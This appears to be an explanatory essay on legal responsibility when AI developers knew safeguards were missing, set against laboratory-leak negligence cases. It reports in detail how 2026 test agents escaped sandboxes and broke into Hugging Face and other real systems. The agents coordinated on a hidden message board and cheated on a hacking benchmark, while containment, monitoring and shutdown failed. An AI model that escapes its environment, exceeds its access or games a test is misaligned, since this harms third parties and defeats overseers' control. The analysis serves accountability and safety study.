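# Responsibility for AI misbehaviour when the developer knew safeguards were missing: the comparison with negligence in hazardous laboratories

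## The argument and the legal ideas it rests on

AI systems sometimes cause harm that nobody asked them to cause. A chatbot may give dangerous advice, an automated car may hit a pedestrian, or an AI agent (a program that carries out long tasks on its own) may escape from the computers its developer was testing it on. Under current law an AI system is property, with no duties and no money, so the victim cannot sue it and has to seek compensation from a person or company. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) compares such a system with a dog, which can injure people but cannot be liable.

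In some cases of AI misbehaviour, the developer had removed a safeguard or had heard that one was failing. A safeguard is any measure that makes misbehaviour less likely or less harmful, such as training a model to refuse certain requests, filtering its output, isolating it or monitoring it. A common view is that such a developer is in the same position as a laboratory that has let a pathogen out. Both have the job of containment, which means keeping a dangerous thing inside the place where people study it. For an AI system, that place is the test environment, or sandbox, a set of computers that should have no way to reach anyone else's. A real example came in July 2026, when OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, disclosed that its models had left a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

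### The argument step by step

Set out in full, the argument runs as follows.

1. The organisation made the dangerous capability, or strengthened it.
2. It controlled the conditions of the work, including where the work took place and which safeguards were on.
3. Escape or misuse was foreseeable: a reasonable person in the organisation's position would have expected that kind of harm.
4. Affordable safeguards were missing, and the organisation knew it.
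5. The harm followed from that gap.
6. So the organisation is responsible for the harm, whatever the system "chose" to do.

Few people would dispute that an AI developer builds its own models and runs its own tests. Foreseeability is harder to establish, and the remaining conditions are harder still. Deciding whether a safeguard was "affordable" requires some way of weighing costs. "Knew" could cover anything from ordering that a safeguard be switched off to receiving a warning that nobody opened. The missing safeguard must also have caused the harm. If a pathogen escapes from a laboratory through the drains, the escape was not caused by the laboratory leaving its front-door alarm switched off.

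The conclusion is also more modest than it may look. It makes the organisation responsible, which is compatible with other people being responsible too.

### Virus leaks and "rogue" models

The virologist Angela Rasmussen (2026), in *Labs With Containment Breaches Shouldn’t Throw Bioweapons*, satirised the year's AI escapes by retelling them as virus leaks. "Lab 1" leaks a new virus into a competing laboratory, and then a second one that reaches Europe. Nobody notices because the viruses make nobody very sick, and Lab 1 admits the leaks only when its infected competitors are about to report it. "Lab 2", across town, has leaked an uncertain number of viruses into an uncertain number of hosts, and has boasted of making some so dangerous that only a few other powerful laboratories may know about them. Between episodes, an ordinary member of the public reacts, at first suggesting that somebody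 should investigate and decide whether the work can safely continue, and several leaks later calling for Congress to step in.

The joke works because those reactions are obvious when a virus escapes. It also makes a fair point about foreseeability, since a laboratory that has had one leak can foresee another. But the satire leaves out what each laboratory knew before its first leak, which would matter a great deal in a negligence case. Rasmussen's real target is self-regulation. Rasmussen writes that virologists work under institutional, local, federal and sometimes international rules and are "not allowed to take catastrophic risks", but accidents still happen under such rules. Rasmussen also has a stake in the matter, having written *Reply to Ebright et al* (2024) with Gronvall and colleagues as part of a dispute among scientists about government oversight of research on enhanced pathogens.

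In *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* (2026), published eight days after OpenAI's disclosure, Kate Klonick, a law professor at St. John's University, had made a more direct case for blaming the developer. Klonick describes three reactions to the Hugging Face break-in. Some people admired how good the models were, others were frightened by it, and a third group, mostly security specialists, suspected that OpenAI had simply built a bad sandbox. Dan Guido of the security firm Trail of Bits called the episode "a containment failure with the safeties turned off".

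Klonick's view is closest to that of the specialists. Klonick objects to OpenAI's account, in which models of extraordinary ability and persistence fight their way out of containment. That account makes the company's apology also serve as advertising, and it obscures the decisions of people at the company, who lowered the models' guardrails for the test and set up the containment. It also affects the choice of remedy. A legal "kill switch" is meant for a machine that is too powerful, but if the problem is an ordinary firm cutting corners, Klonick argues, the better remedies are mandatory incident reports, independent audits of containment, security standards for internal testing, and liability rules for harm to third parties.

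Klonick's framing is persuasive, but its factual basis is less secure. At the time, much of the evidence for a badly built sandbox was OpenAI's own short account and the suspicions of outside experts. Switching off a model's refusals for a test is also not careless in itself, because a model that declines every hacking task reveals little about how well it can hack. The important question is whether the developer strengthened the containment to compensate. More than one side of the debate uses the biological comparison. Andrea Miotti of ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns on extinction risk from AI, likened frontier models to biological weapons after the same incident and concluded that governments should ban superintelligent AI.

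There is some experimental evidence that blaming the machine matters in practice. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, gave 199 American participants short accounts of accidents involving generative AI. The participants divided the fault among the victim, the company deploying the system, the person using it and the system itself, and 36% of them gave the system a share. The researchers then explained that an AI system is not a legal person and asked for a new division. If participants had regarded the system's fault as really the company's, they should have moved the system's share to the company. But in 27% to 73% of the relevant responses, depending on how one counts, some of that share went to the victim or the user.

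The range is wide, the participants read a paragraph online rather than sitting through a trial, and none of the four stories (a fake kidnapping, a weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and a loss of data) involved an escape from a test. Still, the direction of the results fits Klonick's worry. It also fits the observation in *No One to Blame* (2026) that people who see an AI system as human-like may shift accountability onto it, and the complaint in an AIhub article that attributing a failure to the system's "autonomous nature" draws attention away from people's decisions about training, permissions and deployment.

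### The responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias made the opposing claim in *The responsibility gap* (2004), arguing that for some machines there may be no one we can justly hold responsible.

Matthias starts from the idea that responsibility requires control, meaning that a person must know the relevant facts and be able to choose among alternatives in light of them. With ordinary machines, the manufacturer transfers control to the operator through the operating manual. If someone burns the house down while using a candle in the normal way, we blame that person. If the candle explodes, we blame the manufacturer, because the candle's unwritten manual doesn't list exploding as something to expect.

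Machines that learn do not fit this arrangement, because their behaviour changes after they leave the factory. Matthias imagines a Mars rover that learns from experience which ground is easy to cross, and drives into a hole. He also imagines a self-adjusting elevator system that leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and a robot dog that learns that galloping saves its battery and knocks over a child. No programmer wrote the instruction that did the damage in these cases. A programmer could not have found it by inspection either, because a neural network stores what it has learned as many numerical weights that nobody can read directly. If a machine learns by trial and error, its designer has to permit mistakes, or it will learn nothing. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he thinks unrealistic, or face a "responsibility gap" that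 traditional ideas of responsibility cannot close.

Recent writers have extended the worry to AI agents. According to *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), users, developers, deployers and third parties all lack complete control over what an agent does, which makes it hard to blame any one of them. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) considers agents with no identifiable owner and recommends ways to hold the AI itself, or an entity associated with it, accountable.

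The main reply is that fault can lie earlier, in the decision to run the system. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (Lauwaert and Oimann, 2025) gives the example of a driver with epilepsy who knows he might have a seizure, drives anyway, and injures a cyclist when he has one. He has no control at the moment of the crash, but we can still hold him responsible because he knew the risk, was able to weigh it, and
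 chose to drive. On this view, a person is responsible if they played a causal role, were able to deliberate and decide, and knew the relevant risk. They do not also need control over the process once it is running. Ignorance does not excuse a person who should have known the risk. Porter's doctoral thesis (2021) develops a similar idea for people who delegate a task to a machine and later lose control of it.

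Matthias comes close to granting this in a footnote to the elevator example, accepting that the manufacturer might still be responsible for selling elevators of that type if the manual failed to advertise their dangers. In another footnote, Matthias writes that we may know that 97% of elevators run within 1% of their best performance, but that a statistical fact like this is no guarantee against errors and so does not help to settle responsibility. Almost the opposite is true in negligence law. A driver who speeds past a school cannot predict which child will step into the road, or whether any will, but statistical knowledge of the danger is enough to make the speeding careless.

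A model that escapes from a test also differs from Matthias's machines. The makers of the rover, the elevator and the robot dog had already handed them over, whereas a developer testing its own unreleased model is both manufacturer and operator, and chooses the environment in which the model runs.

Lauwaert and Oimann acknowledge that the reply has a limit, because there may be a gap after all where nobody could have foreseen the consequences. In *AI and Responsibility* (2024), Kiener argues that there is no gap even then. In his example, a lorry driver who has taken every care and by bad luck runs over a child still owes the parents an answer, because he caused a kind of harm that drivers have an obligation to guard against. By that standard, the engineers, testers, compliance officers and users behind an AI system may all owe an answer, and the practical difficulty is that there are too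 many responsible people rather than none. I suspect many readers will find the lorry example convincing, but answering, in Kiener's sense, means explaining oneself and perhaps apologising, which does not compensate anyone.

Most of the dispute therefore depends on what the developer could have foreseen. Matthias told The Irish Times (2023) that society had "already sleepwalked" into a responsibility gap much bigger than the one AI creates, because people have become used to harms for which nobody is held responsible. That gap is different because it arises when a responsible person exists but no one pursues the matter.

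### Negligence, recklessness and strict liability

In law, negligence means harming someone by failing to take the reasonable care owed to them. A claimant normally has to prove four things.

- Duty: the defendant had a legal obligation to take reasonable care not to harm people in the claimant's position.
- Breach: the defendant did less than a reasonable person would have done.
- Causation: the harm would not have happened without the breach, and it was close enough to the risk that made the conduct careless.
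- Damage: the claimant suffered a loss of a kind the law recognises.

American lawyers often count five elements of negligence, as Nguyen and colleagues do, by splitting causation in two. What a defendant knew, or should have known, affects whether there was a breach, because a reasonable person does more about a known danger. It also affects whether the harm was a foreseeable result.

Each element can be hard to establish when the defendant is an AI developer. American law imposes a general duty on anyone whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm, but a computer intrusion may cause only financial loss, and courts are slower to recognise a duty to avoid that. Breach is hard to prove when the developer alone holds the records. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, warn that an AI system's autonomy can shield the people behind it by obscuring what they foresaw and intended.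 They suggest that courts examine the system's safety architecture as indirect evidence of how much care its makers took. Negligence also requires damage, so a near miss gives nobody a claim, however careless the conduct was.

Recklessness is worse than negligence because a reckless defendant knows of a serious and unjustified risk and goes ahead anyway. One consequence is that American juries may punish and deter reckless conduct by awarding punitive damages on top of compensation.

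Strict liability does not require carelessness. The claimant has to show that the defendant's activity caused the harm, and it is no defence that the defendant took every possible precaution. Courts apply strict liability only to certain activities and products. Whether AI development is one of them is a separate question from whether a particular developer was at fault.

### Four states of knowledge

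"The company knew" can mean several different things. Suppose a laboratory filters the air leaving its building, and one day the filter fails to stop a virus. The laboratory might have been in any of four positions.

1. It removed the safeguard itself. The director took the filter out because it was slowing down an experiment.
2. It had a warning. A technician wrote to the director that the filter was failing, and work went on.
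3. It ought to have found out. Nobody had inspected the filter for three years, and an inspection would have shown the tear.
4. It could not have known. The filter had passed every available test and failed through a defect that no one had met before.

The legal categories fit this scale fairly well. Removing a safeguard or ignoring a warning can be reckless if the risk was serious and unjustified; otherwise it may be negligent, or even reasonable. Failing to find out what one should have known is ordinary negligence. If the laboratory could not have known of the risk, it is liable only where strict liability applies.

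Removing a safeguard is often the worst of the four, but the director who took out the filter might have sealed the room first. One accident can also involve more than one state of knowledge. A developer may have switched off a model's refusals on purpose without knowing about a hole in its network isolation. Where such a case falls on the scale depends on which gap allowed the harm, and sometimes both did.

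The line between "ought to have found out" and "could not have known" also needs to be drawn carefully. Klonick reports that in the July 2026 incident, OpenAI's models used a previously unknown vulnerability in another company's software. Security engineers know that software contains undiscovered flaws, and foreseeability concerns the kind of harm, not exactly how it happens. The harm could therefore be foreseeable even if, as a defendant might argue, nobody could have guarded against that particular flaw. It would be better to ask whether a careful developer would have let its containment depend on that one piece of software.

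Employers are generally liable for what employees do in the course of their work, so a company is not excused merely because a junior engineer made the careless decision. It is harder to decide what the company knew, because a company knows things only through its people. Whether a warning to one engineer counts as a warning to the company depends a good deal on the engineer's position and duties.

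### Weighing the cost of care

The best-known American answer to the question of how much care is reasonable comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), a case about a sunken barge decided by the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York.

On 4 January 1944 the *Anna C* was moored at a Manhattan pier with a cargo of flour and five other barges tied up outside her. A tug's deckhand and a harbourmaster adjusted her lines badly, and all six barges broke loose. The *Anna C* drifted into a tanker, whose propeller made a hole near her bottom. Two tugs with pumps came to help and could have kept her afloat if anyone had told them she was leaking. But the bargee, whose job was to look after her, had gone ashore 21 hours before the barges broke loose. The court had to decide whether the barge's owner, which was claiming for her loss, was at fault for his absence.

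Judge Learned Hand wrote that the owner's duty depended on three things: the probability P that the barge would break away, the gravity L of the resulting injury, and the burden B of adequate precautions. Leaving out a precaution is negligent when

B < P × L

that is, when the precaution costs less than the loss one should expect without it. In a crowded wartime harbour, with barges constantly moving in and out, the court thought it fair to require a bargee on board during daylight working hours. The owner therefore recovered only two thirds of the damage from the sinking. Hand did not want perfect vigilance. The barge "must not be the bargee's prison", he wrote, and the man had to go ashore sometimes. But the probability varies with the circumstances, and "if a storm threatens, the danger is greater".

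An example with invented figures shows how the formula applies to an AI developer. Suppose that monitoring a model during a test costs $200,000 and that an escape would cause $50 million of damage. Leaving out monitoring is then negligent if the probability of an escape is above 0.4%. With no sign of trouble, the developer reasonably puts that probability at 0.1%. P × L is $50,000, less than the cost of monitoring, so leaving it out is not negligent. Then a researcher reports that the model has been looking for ways out of the sandbox, and a reasonable estimate rises to 2%. P × L is now $1 million, five times the cost of monitoring, so leaving it out has become negligent.

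The report changes what evidence the developer has, not how dangerous the model is. Courts judge care by what a reasonable person would have thought at the time, so warnings matter a great deal in negligence cases.

I have assumed that monitoring would prevent the whole loss. If it would prevent only half, then after the warning, monitoring that costs $200,000 would prevent an expected loss of $500,000. It is still required, but the threshold probability rises to 0.8%. One also has to apply the formula to each safeguard separately. Keeping a model's refusals on during a hacking test might cost no money but ruin the test, which makes B large. A better-isolated network would not ruin the test, so a good reason for removing the refusals does not justify leaving the network open.

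If the possible loss (L) is $5 billion, the same $200,000 of monitoring becomes obligatory once the probability of harm (P) exceeds one in 25,000. Nobody can put a firm number on P for most AI accidents, and L may be even less certain. A developer that tells investors or the public how powerful its models are is in effect supplying evidence for a high L, and will have some difficulty arguing later that no one could have expected serious harm. Hand offered the algebra only as something that might bring the idea "into relief". It is most useful for showing whether a new fact strengthens or weakens the case for a precaution.

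### When nobody else takes the precaution

A developer might reply that its rivals did no better. Hand dealt with that defence in the Second Circuit's *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), fifteen years before the barge case.

In March 1928 two tugs, the *Hooper* and the *Montrose*, were towing coal barges up the coast from Norfolk, Virginia, to New York. They passed the shelter of the Delaware Breakwater in fair weather. A gale then caught them off New Jersey, and each tug lost a barge. The weather bureau broadcast forecasts twice a day, and four other tows had taken shelter at the breakwater after their masters heard the morning report or something like it. The *Hooper* and the *Montrose* missed the more worrying evening forecast because the only radio sets on board were the crew's own and did not work. The master of the *Montrose* testified that he would certainly have taken shelter if he had received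 such a forecast, which was strong evidence of causation.

The tugs' owner did not know that a gale was coming. On the scale of four states, this was something it ought to have found out, and a working radio cost little. Only one company on that coast supplied its tugs with radios, but Hand held that the trade's usual practice did not settle the standard of care. He wrote that a whole calling "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available ...", and that courts must in the end decide what care requires. The barges were also unseaworthy, and the court held tug and barge jointly liable to the owners of the lost coal.

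Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, apply the decision to frontier AI companies. They argue that because reasonable practice can override common practice, voluntary guidance such as the US government's AI Risk Management Framework may already carry legal weight. They also argue that the duty of care has to begin during development, because some of the risk arises before any customer uses the product.

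They describe going without a radio as common practice, and the decision is usually cited as one in which a court overrode an industry's custom. Hand did say that some precautions are so important that a defendant cannot excuse omitting them by showing that everyone else omitted them too. But he also found that there was no settled custom about radios to override. Some tugs had them and some did not, and in that situation a court could say that those who thought the device necessary were right. A young industry in which some developers take a precaution and others skip it is in much the same position.

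## OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, July 2026: what was known and when

In early July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models could hack. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which it now sells. The other was a research model that only a few employees used and the company never planned to release. The test, ExploitGym, consists of 898 tasks in which a model has to exploit a software flaw. OpenAI ran many copies of the models as agents, each with its own task and no permission to contact the others.

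In its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) said it had reduced the models' tendency to refuse hacking requests and had left out the classifiers, the filters that stop its released models from carrying out dangerous hacking. Some of the agents got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, looking for material that would help them pass the test. They ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, collected credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. Two researchers from the testing organisation METR and one from Redwood Research later studied the agents' behaviour at OpenAI's invitation. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimated that about 700 agents took part in the attack.

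### The warnings

Most of the evidence about what the company knew comes from the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August.

| Date (2026) | What the agents did | What people at OpenAI knew |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Reached the internet during training, against the rules | Around this time, an internal team saw forbidden internet access and an agent using an improvised message board |
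| 26–27 June | Took administrator control of a shared internal service during a hacking test | A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June; on-call staff investigated and advised that the test need not stop |
| 4–5 July | Overloaded the same service until it crashed | Responders found the takeover, shut the service down and rebuilt it |
| 7–8 July | Reached the internet again | OpenAI had restarted its hacking tests on 7 July; nobody noticed the new access |
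| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Nobody noticed |
| 19–20 July | Took control of part of OpenAI's own research systems | An alert on 19 July led to an investigation, which found the link to Hugging Face the next day |

The alert of 27 June is the most damaging entry. The on-call staff correctly traced the activity to the hacking test and saw that agents were using a shared service as a message board and to move through the network, but they still advised that the test could continue. The report gives no reason. Perhaps they thought that agents in a hacking test would naturally probe their surroundings, and that the activity was still inside OpenAI's own network.

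OpenAI took the July crash more seriously. It revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the route they had used and reported the flaw to the software's maker. On 6 July, three attempts to reach outside addresses failed, so the fix may have appeared to work. But according to OpenAI, the leaders handling the incident did not know about the message board or understand why communication between agents mattered. The on-call staff had known about the board for eight days by then, and another team had seen an agent using it in late May.

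This example shows how hard it can be to say what a company knows. American law generally treats a company as knowing what an employee learns if the information is material to that employee's job. This rule clearly covers people on call for security alerts, so OpenAI would have trouble arguing that it did not know what they learned on 27 June. The argument that OpenAI knew about the late-May observation is weaker, because the company has not said which team made it or whether the team's members had any duty to pass it on.

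OpenAI's technical report concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". The accompanying blog post, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), says "should have". The second wording is closer to an admission of fault, though OpenAI notes in both that it is speaking with hindsight. A court would ask what a reasonable security team would have done on 27 June with the information it had that day.

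Nobody outside OpenAI has confirmed this timeline. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at the company and received over a thousand transcripts, but the earlier training incidents and OpenAI's own investigation were outside their remit, and they did not check its report. The admissions are probably reliable, since a company facing official investigations has little reason to claim falsely that it ignored warnings. But the list of warnings may be incomplete. An anonymous OpenAI employee told Booth that "related incidents have been happening for a while" (*How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, 2026).

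### Two disclosures

Hugging Face discovered the break-in before OpenAI did. On 16 July, it announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous system of AI agents had entered part of its infrastructure. It had reported the attack to law enforcement but did not know whose model was behind it. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attacker had reached any of OpenAI's data.

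OpenAI discovered the Hugging Face breach because its agents went on to attack OpenAI's own systems, which led to an alert on 19 July. On 20 July, investigators found Hugging Face credentials in the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the intrusion. By then, about a week had passed since the breach (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

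OpenAI publicly disclosed the escape on 21 July. It described the test environment as "highly isolated" and attributed the escape to a previously unknown flaw. It did not mention the warnings in May, June and early July, which it may not yet have pieced together. Readers could reasonably have concluded that OpenAI could not have known its isolation would fail, but that conclusion became much harder to defend after the August report.

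### Three gaps

OpenAI removed the first set of safeguards itself, so it knew they were missing. There is fair evidence that their absence contributed to the harm. When OpenAI later repeated the test with the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT normally uses, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some experiments. This does not settle whether OpenAI was careless to remove the safeguards.

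The second gap, in the isolation, is harder to classify because OpenAI's knowledge changed. OpenAI says it had "tested and validated" the sandbox, and the agents escaped through previously unknown flaws. On those facts alone, it might claim it could not have known. But Heidy Khlaaf, a former safety contractor for OpenAI who is now at the AI Now Institute, told Booth that sandboxes are "notoriously insecure". Khlaaf added that this one was never truly sealed because the models could connect to a service for downloading software. If that is right, OpenAI ought to have found the weakness before any agent did.

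By 5 July, OpenAI had a direct warning, because its agents had taken over that service. OpenAI repaired the flaw the agents had used, and they found another. OpenAI did not know about the second flaw, but it had learned that its models could find new flaws in a service on which its isolation depended. Relying on the repaired service was like fitting a new seal of the same rubber after a solvent had eaten through the first, which a careful laboratory would not do.

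Monitoring failed in two ways. First, the security alerts of 27 June and 5 July gave warning, but people did too little about them. Second, OpenAI had software that reads a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but did not use it on these hacking tests. It was already using the software on many training runs and on most of its employees' work with coding agents. OpenAI has not said whether somebody decided to leave the tests out or nobody thought about it. This differs from *The T.J. Hooper*, where the tugs' owner had not supplied working radios, because OpenAI already had the safeguard and used it on much of its other work.

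OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This estimate is a little optimistic because OpenAI improved the monitors after the incident, when it knew what to look for. It would otherwise be strong evidence that inadequate monitoring contributed to the breach.

### Why developers test with safeguards off

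OpenAI's defence is that nobody can measure the most a model can do while safeguards are holding it back. If a filter blocks half of a model's attempts, the score partly measures the filter. A developer needs to know the model's underlying ability because safeguards sometimes fail. Users can talk models out of refusing, and someone who steals a model can strip its protections. A released model also needs safeguards strong enough for what it could do without them.

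When Hugging Face's staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, the models' safeguards blocked the work because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff had to switch to a model they could run themselves.

Such measurements also affect what a developer does next. On 7 August, OpenAI concluded that Astra, an unreleased model, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability set out in its internal safety policy. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that the policy committed the company to pausing development at that level. If the evidence had understated Astra's ability, the company might have continued development. A developer that never switched safeguards off for such measurements might therefore be less careful overall.

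But this defence covers only safeguards that would change the test result, and isolation and monitoring mostly would not. A model can exploit a flaw in a test program whether or not it can also reach Hugging Face, and a second program can read the model's transcript without affecting its score. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, makes the same case for testing without the usual safeguards, but adds, "That is safe only if the evaluation is appropriately contained."

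These other precautions do cost money. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the company's new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors. Suppose a test needs $1 million of computing, so that monitoring it costs about $200,000, and suppose the monitoring would prevent an intrusion that would cost other people $20 million. On these invented figures, Hand's formula would require monitoring once the probability of an intrusion passed 1%. An estimate below 1% would be difficult to justify after 27 June, when agents were already moving through OpenAI's network.

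Tighter isolation is slower and less convenient. Some tasks need extra software, and OpenAI found that its models were more likely to probe their surroundings when expected tools were missing. But OpenAI cut off the vulnerable service on 20 July and later removed it from these test environments, so it could evidently do without the service.

OpenAI could also have examined the tasks more closely. ExploitGym had warned that some of its tasks might be impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Leaving them out would have weakened the test a little, because a better model might solve some of them, but it would have removed much of the agents' reason to look for a way to cheat.

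Another problem with the defence is that once a developer has switched off a model's refusals and filters, only isolation and monitoring protect everyone else from it. Ram Varadarajan, head of the security firm Acalvio, said in Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* that in such a test "the environment itself becomes the vulnerability, not the model". A developer with a good reason to remove one safeguard therefore also has a reason to strengthen the others, and OpenAI did not strengthen them enough after 5 July.

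### Anthropic's open connection

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs for similar behaviour. In six of them, a Claude model had reached the internet and gained access to real systems at three organisations. The earliest incidents dated from April. All six involved test environments belonging to Irregular, an outside testing company.

These models did not have to break out, because the test machines had a live internet connection. Anthropic attributes the connection to a misunderstanding between the two companies, and its instructions told the models that they had none. The models mostly treated the real systems they came across as part of the exercise. In one run, Claude published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded and ran. When the evidence suggested that a target was real, an older model carried on, another still concluded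 that it was in a simulation, and the newest stopped.

Anthropic says that neither company knew about the connection, but both should have known. Checking whether a machine can reach the internet is one of the simplest tests in computing, and Anthropic accepts that checking the connections beforehand or watching the logs would have helped. When it did look, it found suspicious transcripts on the first day and all three incidents by the second. It had also had an earlier warning. Booth reports that in April Anthropic disclosed that a model in internal use had gained unauthorised access, which a researcher discovered on receiving an email from the model. This weakens any defence that Anthropic needed OpenAI's disclosure to know what to look for.

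A month later, Anthropic admitted in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It had spent much of the spring improving its security, but that work had overlooked evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all".

Anthropic's record is somewhat better than OpenAI's on what staff knew, because there is no sign that its staff received an alert about these tests and let them continue. Its containment was worse, though, because an open connection is easier to anticipate than an unknown flaw in another company's software.

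Dividing the fault between Anthropic and Irregular is harder. A firm is always liable for its own carelessness but usually not for that of an independent contractor it hires, although courts make exceptions for some especially dangerous work. Irregular was in the best position to check its machines. Anthropic supplied models without their usual filters, wrote a false instruction, and had transcripts that would have revealed the problem. Both seem to have been careless, and a jury could assign each a percentage of the fault.

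Those percentages would depend on messages that neither company has published. If Anthropic asked for a sealed environment and Irregular confirmed that it had built one, most of the fault would be Irregular's. If Irregular normally provided internet access and Anthropic never asked, most of the fault would be Anthropic's. Anthropic has said that it is approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone", which is sensible but is not an admission of legal liability.

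### Remedies, and a second escape

OpenAI blocked ExploitGym on 20 July and stopped all work with the research model five days later. On 18 August it announced that it had paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) of its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold. It required stronger isolation for tests of hacking ability and extended the monitoring of models' reasoning to all training and testing in which models as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the work if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

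The company told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", since Astra's abilities had also played a part. Even if they had been a direct reaction, they would be of limited use as evidence. American courts generally do not accept later repairs as proof of negligence, because doing so would discourage firms from making them. A claimant can use such repairs to show that a precaution was feasible, but only if the defendant denies that it was.

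Despite the improvements, on 20 September an agent reached the public internet and a chatbot service during a training run that was meant to use only a stored copy of the web. According to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026), monitoring flagged the escape within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the model ran for about two and a half more hours. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes a statement in which OpenAI said that its safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that an activity is safe enough to go ahead) had "assumed that the model could not access the live internet".

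OpenAI paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. In October it announced that it would no longer let frontier models access the internet during training (Campbell, 2026, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*). According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, the pause ended on 1 October, and a central system can now stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

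The September escape is easier to judge than the July one because the incidents in between had made it more foreseeable. Before the disclosures of 21 and 30 July, a developer might have argued that an escape leading to a real break-in was a theoretical worry. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler wrote in *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents* that two cases in nine days did not establish a pattern, but that the risk was "no longer hypothetical". In August, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude had taken unauthorised actions online during one of its tests. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reported that METR had documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers broke out of tests, faked results or acted against their users' intentions.

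Incidents also help developers estimate risk. Six of Anthropic's 141,006 runs involved break-ins, or about one in 23,500. At that rate, 50,000 runs would produce about two break-ins, and OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in its July experiments. The rate would not carry over exactly, since Anthropic's six runs came from a few faulty set-ups and OpenAI's models and sandbox were different, but a developer cannot dismiss a risk merely because it is tiny in each run.

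Public disclosures make it harder for any developer to claim ignorance, including those that have never had an escape. A company that left a test machine online in October could no longer say, as it could have in April, that few people had thought about the danger. OpenAI's position in September was worse, because it had been warned that its isolation was generally weak, even if it did not know about the particular gap. It also should have known that its shutdown might fail, since a company can test a shutdown before relying on it.

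None of this proves that OpenAI was negligent in September. A developer can take reasonable care and still fail to prevent a foreseeable harm, and OpenAI had done a good deal to reduce the risk by then. It noticed the September escape within minutes, whereas in July its agents had been on the internet for 11 days before the alert that exposed them.

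## Virus escapes from British laboratories: Birmingham 1978 and Pirbright

Two British cases only partly support the assumption, common among people who compare AI developers with leaky laboratories, that a laboratory is held liable for what escapes from it. In 1978 a photographer in Birmingham died of smallpox that came from a university laboratory. International inspectors had criticised the laboratory that May, but magistrates dismissed the prosecution of the university. In 2007 foot-and-mouth disease escaped from Pirbright, a research site in Surrey with old and leaking drains. Some farmers received the full amount they claimed, but others got nothing, even though the judge who rejected their claims assumed that the laboratories had been careless.

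### How Janet Parker caught smallpox

Janet Parker, who was 40, took photographs for the Anatomy Department of the University of Birmingham's medical school. She fell ill on 11 August 1978, and a doctor first mistook her rash for a drug reaction. Doctors recognised smallpox on 24 August, ten months after the world's last known natural case. She died on 11 September. Her mother also caught the disease but recovered.

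The floor below Parker's studio housed one of the few laboratories that still held smallpox virus, run by the virologist Henry Bedson. The government asked a team under the microbiologist R. A. Shooter to investigate. In *Report of the Investigation into the Cause of the 1978 Birmingham Smallpox Occurrence*, Shooter (1980) had no doubt that the virus came from Bedson's laboratory. The virus in Parker's blisters was indistinguishable from Abid, a strain the laboratory had received in May and used on several days in late July.

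It was much harder to explain how the virus had reached the floor above. The laboratory's rules required staff to do all open work with smallpox inside a safety cabinet, which drew air away from the worker and filtered it. The cabinet worked well but was too small, so staff sucked fluid out of infected culture dishes on the open bench beside it, sometimes 90 dishes in a session. They then walked into an outer room in the same gowns and gloves to use the centrifuge, incubators and freezer. Shooter's team thought the outer room could have become heavily contaminated.

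A service duct with gaps around its panels led from the outer room to a disused room about eight feet above. Parker used the telephone there several times a day to order photographic supplies. When the investigators released a harmless tracer in the laboratory, some of it reached the telephone room. They judged the duct the most probable route, mainly because it could explain why Parker fell ill and others did not. Many unvaccinated people used the corridor outside the laboratory, but hardly anyone but Parker used that telephone.

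The team also took seriously the possibility that a colleague had carried the virus on hands or clothes. One member of Bedson's department went into the outer room on most days and had visited Parker at least once in the last week of July. The team could not question Parker or Bedson, who took his own life that September while in quarantine.

### What the inspectors knew

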